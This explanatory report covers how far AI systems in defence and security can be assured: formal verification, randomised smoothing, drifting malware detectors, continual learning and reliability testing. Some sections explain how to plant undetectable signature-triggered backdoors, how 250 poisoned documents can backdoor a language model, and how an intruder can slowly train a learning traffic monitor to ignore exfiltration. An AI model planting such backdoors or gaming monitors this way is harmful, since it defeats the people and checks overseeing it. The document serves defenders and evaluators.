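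Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are still much harder to verify. One set of problems in the competition used two transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classified tiny images with about 60% accuracy. The designers kept them shallow and narrow so that the programs might be able to verify them. A vendor who offers a formal proof of robustness for a large language model is therefore almost certainly describing something narrower, such as a small filter placed in front of it.

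Verification programs can also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organisers include problems with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs, and they hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding can also undermine a proof, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds every calculation. Close to a decision boundary, the same network can give different answers on different hardware.

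The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases in the main track with no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This suggests that verification programs will become easier to write, but the underlying limit on what they can prove remains.

### Randomised smoothing

Formal verification gets harder as networks grow because it tracks every node. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, g, built on the original model, f. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an opponent can change an input without changing g's answer.

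The noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that f labels a noisy copy "truck". The opponent adds a change δ of length r (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). This shifts the distribution of noisy copies by a distance r.

The proof assumes nothing about f except p, so it has to consider the worst f that fits. Such a model would place all its errors where the shift helps the opponent most, which is as far as possible in the direction of δ. Its boundary between "truck" and "not truck" is then a flat wall across that direction. A share p of the original cloud lies on the "truck" side, so the wall must stand at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre, where Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse normal curve as before. After the shift, the distance is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and the share of copies labelled "truck" is

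Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This is more than half as long as the centre of the cloud has not reached the wall. The answer therefore cannot change if

r < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is about 1.16. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 of them. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 1.16 / √150,528 = 0.003, which is about 0.8 of a brightness step on a scale of 255 steps. The earlier attack moved every value by one full step, a change of length 1.52, so this certificate would not cover it.

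A change confined to a small area can be much larger per value, such as about 30 steps for each of 100 values or about 9 for each of 1,000. A sticker would still fall far outside the radius. If it covers a twentieth of the picture and changes the values beneath it by half the full range, the change has a length of about 43, or 37 times the radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. If 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "truck", p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore depends on a statistical estimate as well as a theorem, and the chance that sampling produced a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Sampling also limits the radius R, which would be only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies got the same label.

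The certificate does not cover the original model, so a buyer has to use the smoothed classifier to get the benefit. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction using 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can also make it fail to answer more often. Even 100 runs per frame may be too many for a drone that has to process video.

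### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The results from Cohen and colleagues show this tradeoff, with the best noise level chosen for each radius. The last column gives the radius as an equal change to every pixel value, in brightness steps.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 steps |
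| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 steps |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 steps |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 steps |

These figures are from 2019. Later systems use a diffusion model, the kind that generates images, to remove most of the noise before an ordinary classifier processes the picture. Carlini and colleagues reported 71% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 with this method in 2022. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on their set-up with a classifier that scores 88.6% on ordinary photographs, so certified accuracy is still well below the classifier's accuracy without protection.

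The denoiser can also introduce distortions. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that training the classifier to handle them improved the certificates significantly. Its ImageNet system combines a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million. Together they are more than four times the size of the largest network in the table of competition results.

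*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims a far bigger improvement, with certification almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method, for changes that total up to 3.0 across all pixel values. But the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image. Without a limit on the error of that approximation, the result is an estimate of robustness, not a proof. An improvement this large needs independent checking before a buyer relies on it.

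### What certificates leave out

Both kinds of certificate cover only inputs close to a particular one. A certified accuracy of 71% is an average over test photographs, and it is no better than ordinary accuracy at predicting performance in new terrain. An operator can compute a new certificate for each image in the field, but it would show only that small changes to the image would not change the answer. The desert specialist could be wrong about 40% of snow images and still have valid certificates for many of those wrong answers.

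Losing a turret or being viewed through a new sensor also changes a tank's image by far more than any certified radius. Enlarging the radius would not help, because a set large enough to include every picture of a damaged tank would also include pictures of other things, which the model should label differently. The certificate would have to cover all the changes that preserve the meaning and no others, but nobody has a formula that defines those changes, which include camouflage.

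One way around this is to use a second network to generate the changes. In one VNN-COMP task, a generative model produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verification program checks every version within a given range of settings. Six programs settled all 72 cases and proved 64 of them. Another task links an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, so the input is a few numbers for position and surroundings instead of a camera picture. The best programs proved 59 of its 60 cases. These proofs cover meaningful changes, but they hold only for images that the generator can produce. They don't cover snow on the taxiway, for example, if the generator never learned to draw it.

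### Patches, rotations and poisoned data

*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites work that extends smoothing to patches and image transformations. For patches, the method can hide most of the picture instead of adding noise. Suppose a classifier sees a photograph of a vehicle, 224 pixels wide, through a vertical band 20 pixels wide, and votes once for each of the band's 224 positions. A sticker 50 pixels wide can overlap the band in at most 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 of those positions. At worst, it switches 69 votes from the right label to one other label, so the sticker cannot change the answer if the right label leads by more than 138 votes. The drawbacks are that the classifier must recognise the vehicle from a narrow strip and the buyer must state the largest sticker size in advance.

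Rotation has a single parameter, the angle, so smoothing can add noise to the angle instead of to the pixels. Rotating a digital picture twice does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by the total angle, so the proof has to allow for the difference. Formal methods can also handle camera movement, but so far only over tiny ranges. In a VNN-COMP task on indoor scenes, the leading programs proved 93 of 100 cases, with camera rotations of around 0.00025 degrees either way. Covering a single degree with ranges this small would take about 2,000 proofs for each image.

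Voting can guard against poisoned training data too. A developer divides the data into many parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each part and uses the prediction that gets the most votes. Each inserted example can affect only one model, so m poisoned examples cannot overturn a lead of more than 2m votes. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Guarding against that many would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models, each trained on less than a five-hundredth of the data. That may be feasible for a small malware classifier, but hardly for a large language model.

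### How large a robust model has to be

Some theorems limit what any developer can achieve. One concerns smoothness, meaning how fast a model's outputs can change as its input changes. A bound on this rate can certify that small changes to an input won't change the model's top choice. If no score can change by more than L per unit of distance, a lead of m between the top two scores cannot disappear within a distance of m / (2L). For the same lead, a smaller L therefore guarantees the same top choice over a larger distance.

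Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting the training data smoothly takes d times as many parameters as merely fitting it, where d is the number of values in each input. With n training examples and P parameters, and leaving out constant factors, the bound is

L ≥ √(nd / P).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each. Just fitting them takes on the order of 50,000 parameters, while fitting them smoothly takes about 150 million. With 10 million parameters, L would be at least about 4. These figures are very rough because they leave out constant factors.

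The theorem also depends on several assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, and the model's error on the training examples must be below the level of that noise. The parameters must not be astronomically large. The inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Data from a normal distribution in many dimensions satisfy this condition, but real photographs may not. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without it, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the law to the losses commonly used to train classifiers.

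A buyer can reasonably be suspicious of a small model that fits its noisy training data perfectly and is supposed to respond smoothly everywhere. Bubeck and Sellke show that, under their assumptions, a model must be large to do both. They do not show that size is sufficient, and large networks with ordinary training still fail under attack. A model can also avoid this size requirement by not fitting the noise in its labels.

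### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The other limit concerns models that someone else has trained. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer makes the model check whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and cryptographers believe no efficient method can forge one.

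The first construction hides the backdoor from a tester who can only submit inputs, but one who reads the model's code might notice the signature check. The second construction hides it even from a tester who has the parameters and the training data, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. But it applies to a family of methods that learn from randomly chosen features, not to every deep network. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

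This limit also applies to verification programs. If a small permitted change would trigger the backdoor, a correct program can't prove that no such change exists, and finding the change would amount to forging the signature. The program will therefore run out of time or return no answer. Smoothing is more useful because its theorem holds regardless of how the original model works. If a buyer smooths an untrusted model, no trigger within the certified radius can change a certified answer. Larger triggers, such as a visible patch, may still work.

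Clean test results can't rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted trainer. It makes more sense for the buyer to control the training, for example by supplying the random numbers and having a second team repeat the process. The theorem is about detection, so it doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without finding it.

An outsider who can only poison the data has less power than the trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that reach a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret behind the trigger was simple, and both stayed at chance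 when it was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

The result requires the defender to have labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the model doesn't provide them. It is therefore more useful to investigators who have recorded some of the inputs that set off the backdoor in an incident than to a buyer inspecting a model that has never misbehaved.

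## Can a system adapt in the field without becoming easier to attack?

A detector can get worse without anyone changing it. Suppose a malware detector catches 99% of malicious programs. If attackers rewrite a fifth of the programs it catches until the detector misses them, the miss rate rises from 1% to about 21% (1% + 0.2 × 99%), even though the detector still gives the same answer for every old file. This is concept drift, a gradual change in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

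Malware authors cause much of this drift on purpose. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) describes a collection of Windows malware from 2024 in which 27% to 50% of each month's families had been absent the month before. Harmless software changes too, as *SEED* (2026) points out, so false alarms can also increase.

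### How ordinary tests hide the decay

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Drebin is a linear model that checks an app's code for a long list of features, and MaMaDroid looks at how the app's functions call one another.

Researchers usually tested such detectors by splitting the apps at random into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had been used for testing. A detector tested this way on an app from 2014 has already learned from apps from 2016. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split nearly always puts some relatives of each test program in the training data. In real use, a detector has no training examples from a new family.

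The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With random splits, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Over those two years, recall averaged 48% for Drebin and 20% for MaMaDroid.

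An unrealistic share of malware in the test can hide even this decay. With 90% malware in both training and testing, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, even though the time order was correct. But a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on that test, since its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1.

The realistic scores may still be too high, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only a few antivirus products had flagged, which are presumably the hardest to judge. They also warned that other kinds of software needed their own experiments. A neural network decayed more slowly than the other two detectors, averaging 0.64, but Drebin did better for the first few months. A buyer who can update often might therefore choose Drebin over the neural network.

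### Scheduled retraining

The standard response is to collect recent examples, have experts label them and retrain the model every month or quarter. Labelling is the slow part. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand, and the third column of this table is based on that figure. The scores are averages over the 24 test months.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels needed | Days at 80 a day | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
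|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

In this scheme, experts label the apps the model is least certain about, an approach called active learning. For Drebin, nine days of work recovers more than half of what full labelling would achieve. But full labelling doesn't bring either detector back to its random-split score. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) also found that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

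Minnei, Manca and colleagues later found similar results on Windows in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026). They used 1.5 million files from 2017 and 2018 and allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless files. Without retraining, the detector caught 56.6% of malware on average. Monthly retraining with every file labelled raised this to 86.7%. Labelling only a well-chosen 10% gave about 85%, compared with 79.0% for a random 10%. Part of the detector's decline over time may come from joining two collections with different sampling methods. Labelling 10% of the files also requires well over 100,000 labels, far more than a company labelling 80 files a day could produce in two years.

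Labels can also be wrong at first. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data collection in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A model updated monthly has to train on provisional verdicts, so it may learn to classify some new malware as harmless.

A developer can save work by retraining only when the inputs have changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested this on Android malware in batches of 50. One of their methods groups the files in two consecutive batches into clusters and measures how well separated the clusters are. If this measure changes by more than a set amount from one pair of batches to the next, the method retrains the model. A small neural network was 82.5% accurate without retraining, 96.7% with retraining on every batch and 94.8% with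 this method, which avoided more than 58% of the retraining.

Those accuracies are optimistic. The models only had to tell one malware family from another, and the researchers tuned them on the test data. Each retrained model also had labelled examples from the same batch as its first test files, as if experts had labelled them instantly. The trigger needs no labels, so it is useful for deciding when to pay experts to label files.

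### Adjusting without labels

A system can also adjust to unlabelled inputs while it is in use, which researchers call test-time adaptation. Many image networks rescale the values inside each layer using averages from the training data. If a network trained on desert images is used in snow, the images are brighter and those averages no longer fit. Replacing them with averages from the latest few hundred images takes seconds, needs no expert, and can bring the values back to the range the network learned to handle.

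Adapting a system by subtracting the average of its recent inputs works best when the appearance of the inputs changes but the mix of objects stays the same. If a drone flies over a tank depot, nearly all the latest images contain tanks, and subtracting their average can remove the signal that distinguishes a tank. An opponent who supplies some of the recent inputs can also shift the average, which changes the system's answers on everyone else's inputs.

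Another form treats the model's own confident answers as correct labels. Minnei and colleagues tested a slower version, using these answers in place of expert labels at each monthly update. On the Windows files, recall fell to between 47% and 53%, below the 56.6% of the detector that was never retrained. Using more of the model's answers generally made the results worse, because each confident mistake became a training example for the next version. The method did help when the model first learned from expert labels for 1% or 2% of the new files.

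The difficulty is worse when there is an attacker. If the system confidently labels a malicious file harmless, the file escapes detection, and the next version is trained to treat similar files as harmless.

### Continual learning and forgetting

Continual learning updates the existing model from a stream of new data instead of training a new one on all the data. It can react within minutes if labels arrive that quickly, and it doesn't require keeping all the old data. Its typical failure is forgetting what the model learned earlier. Training lowers the loss on the examples it receives, so when those are all new, an update can ruin performance on old ones.

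A common remedy penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

loss = L_new(θ) + λ · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Here L_new is the loss on the new data, Fᵢ measures how important parameter i was for the old data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, which worked best at 2 for the old malware, and its loss on the new malware is (w + 1)². Without the penalty, training moves w to −1. With Fᵢ = 1 and λ = 1, it stops at 0.5, which is not the best value for either the old malware or the new. Larger networks have more parameters with which to fit both, but keeping old knowledge still conflicts with learning new things. Another remedy is to store old examples and mix some into every update.

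*SEED* argues that forgetting is harmful in malware detection, because old malware families and their typical features often persist or return. An attacker who knows that a detector has forgotten a five-year-old program can use it again.

### Hoffman's argument

Hoffman argued in 2021 that updating and resisting attack pull network defenders in opposite directions. His argument has four steps:

1. Data about normal traffic and current malware quickly go out of date, so defenders may need models that learn while in use.
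2. Attackers produce part of the data that these models learn from. An intruder can get a monitoring system used to the intruder's presence, for example. Hoffman mentions a reported case in which someone uploaded altered ransomware to VirusTotal, a shared malware repository, possibly to corrupt the data.
3. Hardening a model against deception can make it worse at finding ordinary threats. A system that spots infected computers contacting their controllers may miss more unaltered malware traffic after training on disguised traffic.
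4. Attackers don't have the same problem, because they often need only a tool that works once, whereas a defence has to keep working as conditions change.

The argument also applies to customers who have never been attacked. If a vendor updates one antivirus model with data from many clients, events on unrelated networks affect the security of a government network that uses the model.

Hoffman himself qualified the fourth step. An attacker may need to fool a classifier only once in a laboratory, but a real operation has to get through several stages. If there are five, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the whole operation succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). This is good protection for one network if its owner responds to the first alarm. But a criminal who will accept any victim can try ten such networks and has a 98% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent.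 The attacker's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether they need a particular target.

### A detector that updates every month

Li and colleagues tested the third step of this argument on AdvDA, a detector built to cope with drift. AdvDA converts each program file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Every month, the network trains on a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labelled ones. It also learns to represent old and new files in similar ways, so that what it learned from the old files still applies to the new ones.

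Li and colleagues used two attacks. The first used full access to the network to change each value in the image by up to 2/255. The second used only the detector's score, and rewrote the program itself without changing its behaviour. They then hardened the detector by training it on attacked files, either the new ones alone or both old and new.

| Training | Image attack succeeds | Program attack succeeds | Drop in ordinary detection | Hours per update |
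|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 13% | – | 0.24 |
| Attacked images, old and new | 2–5% | no consistent improvement | up to 8% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten programs, new only | 100% | 5% | up to 4% | 0.76 |
| Rewritten programs, old and new | 100% | 3% | 32–44% | 18.40 |

Hoffman was right that hardening can have large drawbacks, as the last row shows. But training on new rewritten programs alone gave most of the protection, reduced detection only slightly and took less than an hour on one graphics card. A defender could repeat that every month. The larger problem is that neither kind of hardening reliably protected against the other attack, so the defender has to guess which attack is coming and update that guess as attackers change.

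The 100% figures are less alarming in practice because an altered image of a file doesn't necessarily correspond to a working program. The second attack is more realistic, and it succeeded only 13% of the time against the unhardened detector, compared with more than 90% against an older detector that doesn't adapt. This shows that a detector that adapts can be harder to fool than one that doesn't, but it isn't evidence that adapting helps, because Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the type of network.

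This experiment did not test the second step of Hoffman's argument, because nobody tampered with the 500 new labels. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model makes that step more worrying, since an attacker who contributes to a monthly update may need to supply only a small part of it.

### Innocent change and planted data

DARPA's *AI Forge* guide argues that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh these risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow for changing threats and conditions. The guide gives no measurements to support this. For malware, monthly retraining recovers much of the lost performance, at least when labels are available. The case for faster learning is stronger for a drone that encounters new camouflage and has no connection to its developer.

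The guide lists three research problems: telling innocent change from planted data, removing the effect of malicious inputs without retraining the whole model, and preventing slow poisoning over a long period. A simple monitor shows why the first is so hard. Let m be the monitor's estimate of a network's normal daily outgoing traffic and x the traffic on a given day. The monitor raises an alarm if x is more than 1.5m, and then updates its estimate:

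m_new = (1 − a) · m + a · x.

The value a sets how fast the system learns. An intruder copying files out of the network can keep the daily total at the alarm limit, which raises m a little each day. The table compares what the intruder gains with what happens when the company's legitimate traffic suddenly doubles.

| Learning rate a | Daily traffic possible without an alarm after 30 days | False alarms after an honest doubling |
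|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 times the original | 4 days |
| 0.01 | 1.7 times the original | 41 days |

Learning slowly limits the intruder but produces six weeks of false alarms, and operators would probably switch the monitor off. No value of *a* solves the problem, because the monitor receives the same numbers whether an intruder is stealing files or a company is gradually moving its backups to another site. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as where the traffic is going or whether somebody authorised the move.

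Drift triggers have a similar weakness. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested three, two of which compare only neighbouring batches of data, so an attacker who changes the data slowly enough might never set off those two. Also comparing new data with an old, fixed reference would reveal slow changes, though an expert would still have to decide whether an attacker had caused them.

### Who supplies the new data in Ukraine?

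Attackers have to send malware to somebody, so defenders receive new samples automatically, whereas an army has to search for examples of its opponent's latest changes. Maven's recovery in the Ukrainian snow, for instance, depended on new satellite images that the Americans gathered. A force also chooses when to change its appearance. A crew can put a net over a vehicle in an afternoon, but the other side may need days or weeks to find enough netted vehicles to train on.

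Drone footage is a biased sample if operators save only what the software detects. Imagine a drone unit that films 100 vehicles, 60 in the open and 40 under nets. The software finds 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 54 open vehicles and 4 netted ones. Netted vehicles are 40% of those filmed but only 7% of the new training data. Retraining on these detections would mostly give the model more examples of vehicles it can already detect. To find the vehicles it missed, someone has to search the footage in which the software found nothing, which is work the software was meant to save.

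Adaptation matters in Ukraine, where camouflage already hides many vehicles from automatic targeting. Decoys add a risk of data poisoning, for instance if a force trains its model on images of painted wooden tanks labelled as real. Continual learning on board the drone would let the model adapt sooner, but it would also remove the analyst who might have recognised the decoys.

### Re-testing after an update

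An update changes the model's parameters, so strictly speaking, earlier test results describe a different model. If a full series of field trials takes six weeks and updates arrive every four weeks, the tested version is always out of date by the time the trials end. A commander then has to choose between the tested version, which may now perform worse, and a newer one that nobody has fully tested.

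A mathematical proof also applies to only one set of parameters, but a computer can repeat the proof when the parameters change. The fastest programs in the 2026 verification competition would need at most about six hours for all 186 ACAS Xu cases, so a developer could check small networks like these after every update. Field trials cover the most realistic conditions, but they are the hardest to repeat because they need aircraft, vehicles and suitable weather.

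Developers can reduce re-testing by comparing each new version with the last one, which software engineers call regression testing. DARPA's guide proposes a form of this called "diff testing". The comparison has to cover individual errors as well as the overall score. Suppose the old version gets 500 of 10,000 files wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong. Of those 400, 150 might be files that the old version got right, including a family of ransomware that is still in circulation. Listing the 150 lets an expert decide whether the trade-off is acceptable. The test set also has to keep old threats to detect forgetting and add new ones to detect drift. The test will still miss a backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger.

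Staged release sends an update to a small share of machines first. If an update wrongly blocks a program on 1 machine in 1,000, a first stage of 5,000 machines will produce about five complaints, and the chance of none is below 1%. Staged release works well for false alarms because users notice them, but missed malware and dormant backdoors produce no complaints. Each stage also gives attackers more time to attack the machines that haven't received the update.

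When something goes wrong, the operator can roll back to the previous version, but that version lacks protection against the newest threats. Rolling back also leaves the bad data in the training set, so the next retraining will bring the fault back unless somebody finds and removes the data. DARPA wants developers to keep signed records of each version's components and to make training reproducible, so that they can trace a fault to the update that introduced it. Such records are much harder to keep for drones that each learn separately in the field, since every drone soon has its own version.

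Another option is to build in guarantees that hold while a model learns. Hoffman called for such guarantees and described a type of classifier that comes close to providing one. A "monotonic" malware classifier counts only signs of malice, so adding harmless-looking material to a file can never lower its score. This guarantee comes from the model's form, not its parameter values, so it holds after any retraining that keeps that form. It would have stopped the trick of adding text from a video game to malware. Such a classifier is less accurate overall, and attackers can still evade it in other ways, such as by removing the signs it looks for. By 2021, Microsoft's antivirus service was using three of them alongside other defences.

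## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

Suppose an army will accept a vehicle detector only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. That limit is strict for image recognition but modest for safety-critical software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry that never allow anyone to assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for such software. It adds that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology also protects its users from the enemy.

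### Failure-free trials

A trial is one use of the system, such as one pass over a possible target, that ends in success or failure. If each trial has a chance p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to reject any system with p of 1/10,000 or more, so they choose n large enough that such a system would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time:

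(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. For another small rate p, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/p. The 95% means that the test would catch an unacceptable system at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the tested system is acceptable, which also depends on what the testers knew about it beforehand.

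A system that is better than required can still fail this test. A detector that fails once in 20,000 uses is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. One that is ten times as good as required has a 74% chance. Testers can allow one failure if they increase the number of trials to about 47,000, which raises the second detector's chance of passing to 92%.

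Now suppose the detector has to meet the standard in 20 environments, and results from one can't be used to predict performance in another. Each environment then needs its own 30,000 trials, or 600,000 in total. Splitting 30,000 trials evenly would leave 1,500 for each environment, enough to show only that the failure rate there is below 1 in 500. Running 30,000 trials in total is adequate if the army cares only about the average failure rate and knows that its missions will have the same mix of environments as the test.

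Whether 600,000 trials are feasible depends on the system. A malware detector that takes a tenth of a second per file can process 600,000 files in 17 hours, but checking its answers takes much longer. A company that labels 80 files a day would need more than a year to label the first 30,000. A drone unit that manages 20 passes a day would need about four years to test one environment and 82 years to test all 20.

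### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same rule to self-driving cars. It calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. The last column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Type of failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time needed |
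|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

Road tests can show whether a self-driving fleet is reliable enough at avoiding crashes, but not at avoiding deaths. The required test distance grows once failures occur. Showing that a fleet causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

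*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the 5-billion figure because it relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the table, which uses the exact rule, and it seems weak even for the 5-billion figure. A fleet would have about 43 fatalities over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock consider the normal distribution acceptable above 30.

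Aircraft standards are far stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, the ratio had risen to 70. Each further gain in reliability took proportionally more testing than the last.

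Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, is less pessimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. That seems right, since testing can show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 when it is feasible to run many trials and the conditions are known, but no test can show a rate of one in a billion.

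### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, that they take place in the conditions of use, and that the system doesn't change. Opponents, shifts in conditions and system updates can each make a successful test misleading.

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes. If they all show one tank from one drone, they are closer to a single trial than to 30,000 independent trials. Failures in use can be linked as well. If one crew finds a way to hide its tank with a net, other crews can copy it, and one weakness can then produce hundreds of misses.

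Conditions of use are the hardest to reproduce. The detector could pass 30,000 trials in the desert but fail 40% of the time in snow. If it flew a tenth of its missions in snow, its overall failure rate would be at least 400 times the limit. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the result to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment places on software. For image models, the straight-line relationship between accuracy in familiar and new environments helps somewhat, but fitting the line requires labelled images from the new environment.

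Random trials are also unlikely to find the rare inputs that an opponent would search for. If one input in a million makes the detector fail, 30,000 random trials have a 97% chance of finding no failures.

Testing has to start over after each update. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a long run without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. A detector updated monthly would need 1,000 trials a day, and each version would be replaced just as its testing finished. Comparing versions can reduce this work, but only by assuming that most of the old evidence still applies.

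### Getting more from fewer trials

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, accelerated testing and tests of chosen scenarios. Each method replaces some trials with an assumption, so the reduction in testing is justified only to the extent that the assumption holds.

Simulation can produce 600,000 trials overnight, but the simulator may leave out whatever causes failures in the field. Testers can check it by recreating real flights in the simulator and comparing the outcomes. Suppose they recreate 300 flights, and the simulated detector succeeds or fails exactly when the real one did. By the 3/p rule, they can be 95% confident that the two disagree less than 1% of the time. So the real failure rate could still be close to 1 in 100, even if all 600,000 simulated trials succeed. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by matching more flights, but not by running more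 simulated trials. Simulation is more dependable for finding failures than for showing that they are rare, because testers can confirm each failure with a real flight.

Testers can also concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause failures. The overall failure rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where wᵢ is the share of uses in condition i and pᵢ is the failure rate there. Suppose that partly hidden vehicles make up 1% of uses and account for every failure. The overall rate is then below 1 in 10,000 if the rate for hidden vehicles is below 1 in 100, which takes only 299 failure-free trials to show. This is a hundredfold saving, but it depends on the claim that nothing fails in the other 99% of uses. If the detector fails once in 5,000 of those, it misses the standard and the 299 trials give no sign of it.

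A factorial design tests conditions in combination, so that each trial provides information about several conditions. Eight conditions with two settings each, such as snow or no snow and high or low sun, have 256 combinations, and testing 100 images of each would require 25,600 images. A well-chosen set of 16 combinations requires only 1,600. Each setting of every condition appears in half of those images, so the effect of snow can still be estimated by comparing 800 images with snow to 800 without.

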